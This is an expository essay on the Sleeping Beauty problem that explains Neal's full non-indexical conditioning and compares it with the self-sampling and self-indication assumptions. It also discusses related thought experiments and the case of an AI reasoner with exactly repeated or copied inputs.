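# Full non-indexical conditioning and the one-third answer to Sleeping Beauty

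## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the two sampling assumptions

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about what a rational person should believe about a coin toss when she does not know what day it is. The philosopher Adam Elga (2000) described it in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday; if it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it and returns her beliefs to what they were when the experiment began. Beauty knows all of this. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed Heads?

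The answer is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Halfers hold that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2, and thirders that it should be 1/3. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) reaches 1/3 by an unusual route. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), Beauty conditions on the fact that someone exists with exactly her memories and experiences, but not on the further fact that she is that person. FNC was meant to replace two assumptions that philosophers already used on such problems, so the case for it begins with those assumptions and the dispute they were meant to settle.

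### One half or one third

David Lewis argued for 1/2 in a 2001 reply to Elga. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 because the coin is fair, and she knows that she will wake at least once however it lands. Waking therefore gives her no new evidence about the coin, so she has no reason to change her credence.

Elga argues for 1/3 by considering what Beauty should believe if she learnt more after waking. When she wakes, she is in one of three situations: Heads and Monday (H1), Tails and Monday (T1), or Tails and Tuesday (T2). If she learnt that the coin had landed Tails, she should divide her credence equally between T1 and T2, because they feel exactly alike to her and belong to the same course of events. Hence P(T1) = P(T2). If she learnt instead that it was Monday, she should give Heads 1/2. The researchers have to wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait to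 toss it until Monday evening, and Elga argues that this change should not affect her credence. She would then be thinking about a fair coin that had not yet been tossed. Hence P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3. The coin landed Heads only in H1, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3.

Elga agrees with Lewis that Beauty learns nothing new, in the sense that waking does not rule out any way the world might be. But her own position in time is now relevant to the coin. If it is Monday, Heads has probability 1/2; if it is Tuesday, Heads has probability 0. Her credence in Heads is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is, which gives 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. Elga accepts the odd consequence that Beauty is right to have a credence of 1/2 on Sunday, even though she is certain that it will be 1/3 the next day, when she will still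 be rational and will have no new information.

Lewis has an odd consequence of his own to accept. Let the researchers tell Beauty, some time after she wakes on Monday, what day it is. If she had 1/2 in Heads just before, she had 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 in each of T1 and T2. The news eliminates T2, and ordinary conditioning gives

P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

So she is now twice as confident of Heads as of Tails, about a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. Neal calls this ridiculous because Beauty at that point knows nothing relevant that would distinguish her from any other well-rested person guessing a coin toss. Lewis accepted the 2/3. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, made the result look worse by adding a million further awakenings after Tails. A halfer who follows Lewis must then give Heads a credence of 1,000,001/1,000,002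 on learning that it is Monday. The change is also a problem for thirders, who must give Heads a credence of 1/1,000,002 on waking, before anyone tells them anything. Bostrom rejects both positions and holds that Beauty's credence should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. On this view, Beauty before the news and Beauty after it are different stages of the same person, and the later stage cannot simply adopt the earlier one's conditional credences. Philosophers who keep 1/2 at both points are called double halfers.

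*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) reports that most published positions are thirder and calls the 2/3 a "bitter pill" that many philosophers will not swallow. The paper challenges Lewis's premise that waking is irrelevant to the coin. It supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no evidence that connects the coin with the day, so she gives 1/4 to each of four cases, one of which is Heads and Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that case, because they would not have woken her on a Tuesday after Heads, and she gives 1/3 to each of the other three. Even if she thinks Tuesday unlikely, her credence in Heads falls below 1/2, provided that while dreaming she gave Heads 1/2 overall and gave Heads and Tuesday some credence. A halfer can object that the original Beauty does not dream, or does not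 reason rationally in her dreams, but this objection is weak unless the halfer can also explain why a dream with no bearing on the coin should change the answer.

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) defends the halfer answer but agrees that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports 1/3. Schwarz asks which way of updating, judged from Sunday, would leave her with the most accurate beliefs given that she is liable to lose her memory, and argues that the best one has her wake with credence 1/2. Schwarz concludes that in cases of memory loss a rational person may have to believe something other than what her present evidence supports. FNC is a rule about what the evidence supports, and on that question Schwarz agrees with the thirders.

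### Betting at each awakening

Neal also uses a betting argument. Beauty knows that at every awakening someone will offer her a bet that pays her $2 if the coin landed Tails and costs her $3 if it landed Heads. With a credence of 1/2 in Heads, she expects to lose 50 cents (2 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/2), so she declines. With a credence of 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents (2 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3), so she accepts.

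Beauty profits in the long run if she accepts the bet every time she wakes. She loses $3 in a run that lands Heads and wins $4 from two bets in a run that lands Tails, so she gains 50 cents a run on average. She can work this out on Sunday, and will then want her later self to accept. If she wakes with a credence of 1/2 and declines, she goes against her own plan, although by the halfer's account she has learnt nothing since she made it.

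It is less clear how much this proves about belief, because the coin also decides how many bets there are. A halfer might reason that she will make the same choice at every awakening, so accepting gives her a half chance of winning $4 and a half chance of losing $3. Her expected gain is 50 cents, so she takes the bet even though her credence is still 1/2. Bostrom considers a related reply, that a test with more bets on one side is unfair. He grants that this reply fails when the researchers repeat the experiment many times, because almost exactly two thirds of awakenings then follow Tails. In that case he too recommends a credence in Heads of about 1/3, and for two runs he recommends 5/12. Neal answers that this concession covers only a Beauty who cannot tell one run from another. If she remembers how many runs she has been through, she faces a single coin each time, but her long-run winnings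 are the same.

### Reasoning as if drawn at random

A question about indexical information underlies both answers. This is information about one's own place in the world rather than about what the world contains, and one expresses it with words such as "I", "here", "now" or "today". Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, gives the example of believing that today is 1 January 2023, which locates the believer in time. Beauty could know that the coin landed Tails, and therefore know the whole course of the experiment, and still not know whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

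Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) is a rule for handling this sort of ignorance. According to SSA, one should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers in one's reference class. This is the set of observers one counts oneself among, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković explains the idea with urns. Someone draws ball number 7 from an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million, and concludes with near certainty that it holds ten. SSA allows people to reason in the same way about their own position among observers. Beauty is a single observer who may wake more than once, so her reference class consists of awakenings.

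The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Ćirković traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Dennis Dieks and the name to Bostrom, who opposes the assumption. SIA is used here only together with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), and the combination is labelled SSA+SIA. The alternative, SSA without SIA, accepts SSA and denies SIA.

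The reference class here is Beauty's awakenings during the experiment. Under SSA without SIA, Heads and Tails each start with probability 1/2. Heads has one awakening, which receives the full 1/2. Tails has two, and Beauty reasons as if either were equally likely to be her current one, so each receives 1/4. Beauty cannot tell the awakenings apart, so what she observes on waking is equally probable after Heads and after Tails, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

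Under SSA+SIA, Beauty first multiplies the probability of each outcome by its number of awakenings. This gives Heads a weight of 1/2 × 1 and Tails a weight of 1/2 × 2, so Heads starts with probability 1/3 and Tails with 2/3. SSA then divides the 2/3 equally between Monday and Tuesday. Her observations are again equally likely under Heads and Tails, so the probability of Heads remains 1/3.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
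|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA without SIA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA+SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The top row has Lewis's numbers and the bottom row Elga's. (The last column assumes that Beauty conditions on the news in the ordinary way, which double halfers deny.)

### Why the reference class cancels

These results depend on counting only Beauty's awakenings, and SSA contains no instruction to count only those. Neal works out the effect of the choice with two hypotheses, A and B, that are equally probable beforehand. Write c(A) for the number of observers in the reference class if A is true, and d(A) for the number of them who have the same data as you; c(B) and d(B) are the corresponding numbers if B is true. Under SSA, the chance that a random member of the class has your data is d(A)/c(A) if A is true. So, without SIA,

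P(A | your data) = [d(A)/c(A)] / [d(A)/c(A) + d(B)/c(B)].

A different class means different values of c, and in general a different answer. Adding SIA multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the size of its class. In place of d(A)/c(A) the formula now has c(A) × d(A)/c(A), which is simply d(A):

P(A | your data) = d(A) / [d(A) + d(B)].

The size of the reference class does not affect the result, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your data.

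For Beauty, A is Heads with d = 1 and B is Tails with d = 2, so SSA+SIA yields 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 whoever else is in the class. Without SIA, the answer depends on the other members. Suppose the class also contains N awakenings, of other people or of Beauty on other days, that happen however the coin lands. It then has N + 1 members after Heads and N + 2 after Tails, and the first formula reduces to (N + 2)/(3N + 4). With N = 0 this is the halfer's 1/2. With N = 2 it is 2/5, which Neal also gets by adding a second sleeper whom the researchers wake on both days regardless of the coin. With N = 100 it is about 0.336, and if the class includes every human awakening, it is practically 1/3.

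This is a problem for deriving 1/2 from SSA, because the derivation works only if Beauty excludes all other sleepers from her reference class, and Neal finds the wide class more natural. Bostrom has compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior probability, where many people accept some freedom. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts, which should not influence anyone's beliefs about a coin.

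Neal also rejects SSA+SIA, although it gives the answer he thinks is correct. SSA introduces a reference class and SIA cancels its effect, so the pair probably does not describe the real reason for the answer. Neal calls both assumptions ad hoc and gives them up, whereas Ćirković makes a similar objection to SIA but keeps SSA. Neal was also motivated by problems in cosmology. Under SIA, a philosopher could declare a theory that predicts ten trillion intelligent species a trillion times likelier than an otherwise equally plausible theory that predicts ten, and maintain this against almost any experimental evidence. SSA without SIA leads to the Doomsday Argument, according to which your being roughly the 60 billionth human is evidence that humanity will die out early.

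## How conditioning on all of Beauty's experience gives one third

Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) needs no reference class. If E is the full description of a reasoner's memories and present experience, down to the smallest detail, she conditions only on the fact that someone has E. For any hypothesis A, this gives

P(A | someone has E) = P(A) × P(someone has E | A) / P(someone has E).

To apply full non-indexical conditioning, Beauty has to estimate the probability, under each hypothesis, that a person with her memories would exist at some time and place.

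Neal regards this as ordinary probabilistic reasoning without the usual shortcuts. Someone forecasting tomorrow's weather should condition on the barometric pressure, but can save effort by ignoring the name of her kindergarten teacher, even if she remembers it. A fact is irrelevant to a hypothesis if conditioning on it leaves the hypothesis's probability unchanged, so including an irrelevant fact does no harm, but omitting a relevant one can. Weather forecasters know roughly which facts are relevant, but people disagree about this in puzzles about observers, so Neal recommends conditioning on everything.

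Leaving out "I" and "now" needs a separate defence, because these words seem to carry information too. Neal argues that a person's memories normally pick her out uniquely, so adding "and that person is me" changes nothing. Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, restates this argument and goes further, claiming that "Today is Monday" cannot have a probability. Probability theory extends classical logic, in which a proposition keeps the same truth value throughout a problem, but "Today is Monday" is true on one day of the experiment and false on the next. Van Horn's claim seems too strong, because the mathematician Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, constructs a standard probability space for Beauty in which each outcome is a pair, a coin result and a day, and "it is Monday" is an ordinary event. But the axioms of probability do not determine how likely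 Beauty should think such events are, so Barlow has to add further principles, a step FNC avoids.

### Recording three coin flips

Neal tests whether one can reason without using "I" on an example that involves no memory loss. Researchers recruit you and some other people for an experiment. From what you know of budgets in experimental philosophy, you think the number of subjects, N, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20. Each subject goes to a separate room, flips a fair coin three times and records the result. You record HTT (heads, tails, tails). What should you now believe about N?

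Suppose you condition only on the fact that someone recorded HTT. Each subject does so with probability 1/8, so at least one of n subjects does with probability 1 − (7/8)^n. By Bayes' rule, N = 1 then has probability 0.0093 and N = 20 has probability 0.0690. Neal objects that you were bound to record some sequence, so the particular one should not affect your beliefs about N. He also argues that your being recruited should favour large experiments more strongly than these figures do.

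Indexical information corrects both faults. If the researchers chose from a pool of M people, the chance that they recruited you is n/M, and the chance that you then recorded HTT is 1/8 whatever n is. M and the 1/8 cancel, and the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, so the probability that N = n is n/210, which rises from 0.0048 for N = 1 to 0.0952 for N = 20. An experiment with twenty subjects is now 20 times as probable as one with a single subject, compared with about 7.4 times in the first calculation.

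FNC gives the same answer without the word "you". It conditions on the fact that some subject who recorded HTT has your age, hair colour, kind of schooling, and tastes in music and food. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given recruit has all these traits. The probability that a given recruit has them and records HTT is ε/8, and the probability that at least one of n recruits does is almost exactly nε/8. The ε/8 cancels, and the result is again n/210.

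The extra details are unrelated to N, but they help by making the description rare. Twenty subjects will record HTT two or three times on average, but one recording is enough to make it true that someone recorded it. The probability that someone records HTT therefore rises only from 0.125 with one subject to 0.93 with twenty. If a description instead fits one person in a thousand, twenty subjects are 19.8 times as likely as one to include somebody who fits it.

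Barlow finds the mistaken version of this reasoning in a 2007 physics paper by Hartle and Srednicki. In the example, a universe goes through 1,000 cycles, nearly all of which contain observers. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only one is. If you see red but condition only on the fact that someone sees red, the theories stay about equally probable, because this fact is nearly certain on both. Barlow conditions instead on the indexical fact that you see red, which lowers the probability of the theory with one red cycle to 1/1001. FNC gives about the same answer if your description is detailed enough to be improbable in any one cycle. Barlow warns that replacing what one knows with a weaker consequence of it can lead to wildly wrong answers. "Someone has my memories" is weaker than "I have these memories", so FNC can go wrong in this way whenever the description is not close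 to unique.

### Two chances for one experience

Beauty's two awakenings are alike in every way that seems to bear on the coin, but they are not identical. As Neal points out, a fly on the wall may crawl upwards on Monday and downwards on Tuesday. Her heart rate and blood glucose will also differ slightly, affecting her thoughts at least a little. Neal treats all such differences as random. Let ε be the probability that Beauty has exactly her present experience on any given day she wakes.

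If the coin landed Heads, she wakes once, and the experience occurs with probability ε. If it landed Tails, she wakes twice, and the probability that it occurs at least once is almost 2ε. Therefore

P(Heads | someone has this experience) ≈ (1/2 × ε) / (1/2 × ε + 1/2 × 2ε) = 1/3.

Since ε cancels, Beauty does not have to know its value, only that it is very small. After Tails there is a slight chance that both days bring the same experience, so the probability that she has her exact experience at least once is a little under 2ε, and her credence in Heads is a little over 1/3. For a real person ε is far smaller than one in a thousand, but even at that value her credence would be 0.33344 if the two days varied independently.

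Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) gives thirders an answer to Lewis that Elga did not have. Elga agreed with Lewis that waking rules out no way the world might be, but under FNC it does. On Sunday Beauty knew that she would wake, but not that the experiment would include an awakening with this fly and these passing thoughts. She now knows that it includes at least one such awakening, which is about twice as likely after Tails as after Heads. Van Horn, until then a convinced halfer, called this the only explanation they had seen of what Beauty learns. Van Horn objects that other thirders drop Sunday's probabilities and adopt a new set for Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, and Tails and Tuesday. These thirders treat the three as mutually exclusive, although after Tails Beauty wakes on both days. Under FNC, Beauty keeps Sunday's probabilities and conditions on a new fact.

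FNC also gives the right answer when the researchers tell her that it is Monday. Her experience then includes hearing this, which can happen only on Monday. She wakes on Monday however the coin lands, so this experience is equally probable after Heads and after Tails, and her credence in Heads rises to 1/2. Elga had to assume this value to derive 1/3, but both values follow from FNC's single rule.

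### Why the answer matches SSA+SIA

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions together (SSA+SIA) also give 1/3. SSA+SIA weights each hypothesis by the expected number of observers who have your data, while FNC weights it by the probability that there is at least one. If hypothesis A implies c(A) observers, each with a chance ε of having your data, the expected number is c(A) × ε. When this product is close to zero, the probability of at least one such observer is nearly the same, because a second is very unlikely. For Beauty after Tails, if her experiences on the two days are independent, the two quantities are 2ε and 2ε − ε². Barlow proves that if no two observers ever see the same thing, conditioning on "some observer sees this" gives exactly the thirder's indexical answer. The rules can differ noticeably only where duplicates are a real possibility, because an expected number can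 keep growing while a probability cannot exceed 1.

Van Horn's follow-up, *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* (2018), gives a more intuitive reason for the match. An experience that is unlikely to recur can name the day on which it happens. Beauty can then say "the day on which Beauty has this experience" instead of "today", and statements about that day are plain statements about the world. As long as the name fits only one day, the usual thirder arguments are sound.

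Neal also works out what one would have to add to FNC to get 1/2. Every observer would need to have a unique essence, besides her memories, and know what it is. Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday would have different essences. If she conditions on both her memories and her essence, a second awakening does not give her evidence another chance to occur, because Beauty on the other day would have the wrong essence. Her evidence is then equally probable after Heads and Tails, so her credence stays at 1/2. Neal thinks that SSA without SIA amounts to this, and finds the essences mystical and, in Beauty's case, contrived. Even with essences, getting 1/2 requires the further assumption that a second awakening would not make it more likely that an awakening with her present essence exists. Denying that assumption means accepting SIA.

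### Beauty and the Prince

Neal has two further arguments for 1/3 that don't rely on FNC. One uses a companion observer, an imagined partner who shares the reasoner's information. If two rational people with the same information disagree about a matter of fact, at least one of them has made a mistake in reasoning. Neal concedes that this test may not settle every question, since several incompatible sets of principles could each make companions agree.

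Beauty's companion is the Prince. He sleeps in the same room and takes the same kind of drug, but the researchers wake him on both days however the coin lands. Suppose he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too. After Heads she is awake on only one of his two days, so the chance of this is 1/2. After Tails it is certain. The Prince's credence in Heads should therefore be

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

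Halfers have no reason to dispute this, because the Prince wakes twice however the coin lands, and Barlow shows that the halfer and thirder rules give the same answer when the number of awakenings is fixed.

The Prince tells Beauty his conclusion. She agrees that it is correct for him, and she knows everything he knows, so it is hard to see why her answer should be 1/2. The argument still holds if the researchers forbid them to talk, since she can work out what he must think, or if he is behind a curtain, as long as she knows he is there. Neal then asks whether it would matter if the Prince were not there at all.

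If both of them reason by SSA without SIA, their answers depend on the reference class:

| Awakenings in the reference class | Beauty's credence in Heads | Prince's, before he looks at Beauty | Prince's, after he sees her awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one's own | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Beauty's and the Prince's | 2/5 | 4/7 | 2/5 |
| All human awakenings | about 1/3 | about 1/2 | about 1/3 |

In the middle row, Beauty's probability of Heads is 2/5, the figure already given for a class with two extra awakenings, because the Prince wakes twice however the coin lands. The Prince has 2/3 of the awakenings after Heads and 2/4 after Tails, so his probability of Heads starts at 4/7, or odds of 4 to 3. Seeing Beauty awake halves those odds to 2 to 3, so his probability also becomes 2/5.

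The companions disagree only in the top row, the one halfers need. Neal proves more generally that companions who use SSA without SIA can be sure of agreeing only if they share a reference class that includes them both. This makes SSA awkward to use, because one must first know everyone with whom one ought to agree. Adding a second prince would also change the 2/5 to 3/8, although his presence would give no information about the coin. The 2/5 also conflicts with the idea that led people to 1/2, that Beauty learns nothing by waking.

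A determined halfer can accept the disagreement, but this is harder in an example by the philosopher Pittard, which Barlow discusses. Four people go to sleep, and the experimenters pick one at random to be the Waker. Three times in the night they wake the Waker together with one of the others, a different one each time, and let the pair talk. Everyone forgets each awakening afterwards. If you wake and find yourself with one other person, one of you is the Waker, and by symmetry the chance that it is you is 1/2. Under the halfer rule that chance remains 1/4, as it was at the start, so you must give your partner 3/4. Your partner gives you 3/4 for the same reason. The two of you can tell each other everything you know and still each be confident that the other is the Waker. Pittard remains a halfer despite this example. The companion argument is not a proof, because it assumes that people who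 share all their information should agree about the coin, and a halfer can reject that assumption. Rejecting it seems hard to defend, because a halfer then has to say what Beauty knows about the coin that the Prince does not.

In a comment on Van Horn's post, Neal gives Beauty a brother who stays outside the experiment. At each awakening she can send him advice on a bet, but he sees only her last message. One bet wins $90 on Heads and loses $100 on Tails, and the other reverses these terms. He will bet at most once on a fair coin, so she should advise him to take neither. A thirder reaches this conclusion because she ignores Tails and Monday, when her message will not count, and finds the two remaining cases equally likely. A halfer with Lewis's credences finds Heads and Monday twice as likely as Tails and Tuesday, so she recommends betting on Heads. She can avoid this mistake by choosing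 one policy in advance for all her awakenings, but then her credences on waking don't guide her decision. Unlike when Beauty bets at each awakening, the number of bets here does not depend on the coin.

### The Sailor's Child

Neal's other argument uses a story without memory loss. A sailor travels between two ports and stays with a woman in each. Both women want a child by him. He tosses a coin and decides to have one child if it lands Heads and two, one with each woman, if it lands Tails. If it lands Heads, the mother will be the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, a book he owns but has not read. You are his child. You know all this, but you do not have the book, and neither you nor your mother knows whether he had a child with the other woman. How probable is it that you are his only child?

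The chance that he had a child with your mother was 1/2 after Heads and 1 after Tails. Your existence is therefore twice as probable after Tails as after Heads, so the probability that you are an only child is 1/3. Neal suggests that anyone who doubts this should ask the mother, who has the companion's role in this story. She existed however the coin landed, so her child's birth is clearly evidence for her about the toss.

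Suppose you later find a copy of the guide, and it lists your city first. Your father would have had you whichever way the coin landed, so your birth is no longer evidence about the toss, and the probability of Heads returns to 1/2. Neal compares this to telling Beauty that it is Monday. If your city came second, you would know that the coin had landed Tails, as Beauty would if she learnt that it was Tuesday.

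Neal had hoped that this story would settle the matter, and asked Van Horn about it in the 2018 discussion. Van Horn accepted 1/3 for Beauty but doubted that the two problems were the same. Van Horn thought the Sailor's Child corresponds to a changed experiment in which Beauty can never have the same experience on both days and, after Heads, a second coin decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday.

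Neal's 2006 paper contains a reply to the first point. Neal argues that two of Beauty's awakenings would be distinguishable, just as the lives of two half-siblings in different cities would be. The awakenings differ less dramatically, but Neal thinks this only makes the right answer harder to see. We can think of the Beauties of Monday and Tuesday as "children" of the Beauty who fell asleep on Sunday, and how closely they resemble each other doesn't matter. The second coin is needed only if Monday stands for one particular city. If Monday stands for whichever city the guide lists first, as Neal's comparison implies, then the "Monday" child is always the one who exists after Heads, and your ignorance of the guide corresponds to Beauty's ignorance of the day.

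A halfer can still point out that Beauty was certain to wake, whereas your mother had only a 3/4 chance, before the toss, of having a child, and so learned something from your birth. The parallel holds only if the child is compared with this particular awakening and its details, which might never have occurred, rather than with the bare fact that Beauty wakes. FNC requires that same comparison, so the Sailor's Child is less independent of FNC than the Prince is.

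## Identical awakenings, AI agents and exact copies

Beauty's credence in Heads is just above 1/3 only if her two awakenings are almost sure to differ. In *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, Van Horn drops this assumption and derives a general result for FNC. Beauty's experience stream is everything she has perceived and remembered since waking, and p is the probability that a particular stream occurs on a given day when she wakes. Nothing she perceives bears on the day or the coin, so p is the same for Monday after Heads, Monday after Tails and Tuesday after Tails. The calculation also uses the match probability, q, which is the chance that the same stream occurs on the other day, given Tails and this stream on one day.

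After Heads, the stream occurs with probability p. After Tails, adding the two days together gives 2p, but this counts twice the case in which the stream occurs on both days, which has probability pq. The stream therefore occurs at least once with probability 2p − pq, or p(2 − q). Heads and Tails were equally likely on Sunday, so

P(Heads | someone has this stream) = p / [p + p(2 − q)] = 1/(3 − q).

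Only q affects the answer. Suppose the experimenters put a white or black marble, chosen at random, beside Beauty's bed on Monday, and swap it for the other color if they wake her on Tuesday. Her two streams are then certain to differ, so q = 0 and her credence in heads is exactly 1/3. If the days vary independently, as Neal assumed, q equals p, which is tiny for a person. If Tuesday repeats Monday exactly, q = 1 and her credence is 1/2. In that case, a second awakening gives the stream no extra chance to occur, and Lewis was right that Beauty learns nothing relevant by waking. The experimenters can produce any value in between by repeating Monday's experiences on Tuesday with probability q and otherwise ensuring that they differ. Van Horn concludes that the usual statement of the puzzle leaves the exact answer open.

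The answers from the sampling assumptions do not depend on q. SSA+SIA gives 1/3 because, after Tails, the expected number of awakenings with Beauty's stream is 2p whether or not the two days match. SSA without SIA gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only her own awakenings. When q = 1, FNC gives the double halfer's answers, 1/2 both before and after the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday.

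### Coloured paper

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, had already used a device like the marbles. A friend of Beauty's on the experimental team rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If the number is odd, he puts out red paper for her to see on Monday and blue on Tuesday; if it is even, he reverses the colours. Beauty wakes and sees red. After Tails she was certain to wake on the red-paper day, but after Heads she had only a 1/2 chance, because she wakes only on Monday. Conditioning her Sunday credences on waking on the red-paper day gives

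P(Heads) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

This derivation does not need Elga's assumptions about how Beauty should divide her credence between Monday and Tuesday, or about what she should believe when she learns which day it is. It replaces "today" with "the red-paper day", so ordinary conditioning applies.

Titelbaum then argues that the original puzzle must have the same answer. Just before Beauty sees the paper, she knows that seeing either colour will make her credence in heads 1/3, so her credence should already be 1/3. FNC does not support this step if the awakenings are otherwise identical, because q is 1 until she sees the paper. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has proposed a rule that likewise gives 1/2 without the paper and 1/3 with it, and Titelbaum considers this difference a serious problem for the rule.

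Jessi Cisewski and four co-authors published a model in 2016 that is close to Van Horn's. In it, Beauty's new evidence is the disjunction that she has experience x on Monday or on Tuesday. She conditions her Sunday probabilities on this, without using any statement about "today". Schervisch (2017), in *Sleeping Beauty’s Credences*, presented this joint work as showing that halfers and thirders reach conflicting answers because they make different modelling assumptions. The value of q in Van Horn's formula is one such assumption. One can object that the disjunction omits Beauty's knowledge that she is awake today. The omission is harmless when x can occur on only one day, but harder to defend when x occurs on both.

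### An AI that receives random bits

A computer program, unlike nearly all people, could have exactly the same experience on two mornings. Van Horn imagines Beauty as an AI whose only input after waking is a sequence of 0s and 1s, each chosen independently and with equal probability. After n bits, the chance that the two days' sequences match so far is 2^−n, so her credence in Heads is 1/(3 − 2^−n). It is 1/2 before any bits arrive, 2/5 after one and about 0.3334 after ten. Her credence depends only on the number of bits, so she can predict every change. Some readers took this as an objection to the whole approach.

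Another worry is that an AI with a credence of 2/5 will bet badly if someone offers her a bet at every awakening. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* addresses this by correcting the payoffs. Any decision method Beauty uses must give the same decision whenever she has the same information. If she receives the same stream at both awakenings, her choice settles both bets. If the streams differ, she could in principle choose differently on the other day, so her choice settles only one.

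Let each bet pay h on Heads and t on Tails, with losses as negative numbers. Given her stream, Beauty is in one of three cases:

| Case | Probability on Sunday | Probability given the stream | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | p/2 | 1/(3 − q) | h |
| Tails, stream on one day only | p(1 − q) | 2(1 − q)/(3 − q) | t |
| Tails, stream on both days | pq/2 | q/(3 − q) | 2t |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives an expected gain of (h + 2t)/(3 − q). If Beauty always accepts the bet, her average gain per run of the experiment is (h + 2t)/2. The two gains have the same sign because 3 − q is always positive, so Beauty accepts exactly those bets that make money in the long run.

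The correction matters most when q is large. A bet that wins $2 on Tails and loses $3 on Heads earns 50 cents a run on average. If the AI counts only one bet, she expects to lose 50 cents before any bits arrive, so she declines. After one bit she expects to break even, and from the second bit onwards she accepts. If she counts matching bets twice, her expected gain starts at 50 cents and falls towards 33 cents, so she always accepts. But a halfer who always counts Tails twice makes the same choices, as does a thirder who always counts it once. Bets at every awakening therefore show that a credence between 1/3 and 1/2 need not cost Beauty money, but they give no reason to prefer FNC to either of these approaches.

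### Controlled inputs and exact copies

Lewis described Beauty's total evidence as exactly the same on Tuesday as on Monday, and Elga allowed that she might know on Sunday precisely what she would experience on waking. Neal knows of no argument on either side that explicitly assumes identical awakenings, but he thinks the assumption affects how people see the problem. He considers perfect memory erasure only mildly fantastic, but two identical mornings "arguably impossible in principle".

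Software makes identical awakenings possible. Barlow suggests that using an AI able to reason about probability as well as the ablest humans would remove some quibbles about the experiment. The cells could be virtual, and the experimenters could tightly control what the AI observes and completely erase its memories. They could also run identical copies at the same time instead of waking one AI on successive days. Titelbaum describes a human version of this, in which a perfect copy of Beauty wakes at the same moment in an indistinguishable room. Beauty then wonders which of the two she is instead of what day it is, and Titelbaum thinks the two puzzles have the same structure.

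Barlow's argument for 1/3 applies to exact copies as well. Someone outside telephones the cell that is occupied however the coin lands, and the AI there answers. The caller's credence in Heads is 1/2, and the AI's should be the same because the two now have the same information about the coin. If the AI also thinks that, given Tails, it is equally likely to be in either cell, its credence before the call must be 1/3. FNC also gives 1/2 once the telephone rings, because the call is then part of the AI's experience. But it gives 1/2 before the call too, since it assigns no probability to "I am in this cell" and so the AI cannot reason backwards to 1/3. A thirder can fairly object that the AI is uncertain which cell it is in and that FNC cannot represent this uncertainty.

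In the comments on Van Horn's second post, a reader imagined a world in which people are split into copies, and copies deleted, every day. The reader was confident that its inhabitants would not look for random details to tell their copies apart before deciding what to believe. Neal was unsure how such people would reason. They would have to settle, for instance, whether two duplicates with identical experiences are different people and count twice in moral calculations. Neal added that anyone able to duplicate an AI could usually control all its experiences too, so it is hard to see how the duplicate could know anything about the outside world. The reader replied that people accustomed to copying would be better placed to judge than we are, because probability theory was developed without considering such cases. Neal agreed, but doubted that we can imagine their outlook well enough to overturn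 ordinary reasoning.

Neal's remark about knowledge gives a controlled AI good reason to distrust what it has been told. It does not settle what the AI should believe if it does know the procedure, as the puzzle stipulates for a human Beauty. Exact copies are now a realistic case for software, and if the AI knows the procedure, FNC gives 1/2 for them while SSA+SIA gives 1/3.

Neal had earlier considered exact copies in discussing Newcomb's Problem. You may take both of two boxes or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a very accurate Predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Neal argues that the Predictor could be so accurate only by simulating your brain in detail. If a mind depends only on how a brain functions, the simulation is conscious, and you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, your choice determines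 what goes into the second box, so you should take only that box. More generally, Neal argues that an assumption as strong as the Predictor's accuracy changes what else one can assume, and that ignoring this can produce a false paradox.

### Very large universes

A large enough universe would contain exact copies of people without anyone making them. Suppose that, according to some theory, m people on average have exactly your memories. If they arise independently, the probability that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−m). For small m this is almost exactly m, so a theory with m = 0.002 makes the existence of your memories twice as probable as one with m = 0.001. For m = 10 and m = 20, the probabilities differ by less than one part in 20,000. Somebody almost certainly has your memories on either theory, so conditioning on that fact provides almost no evidence for one over the other.

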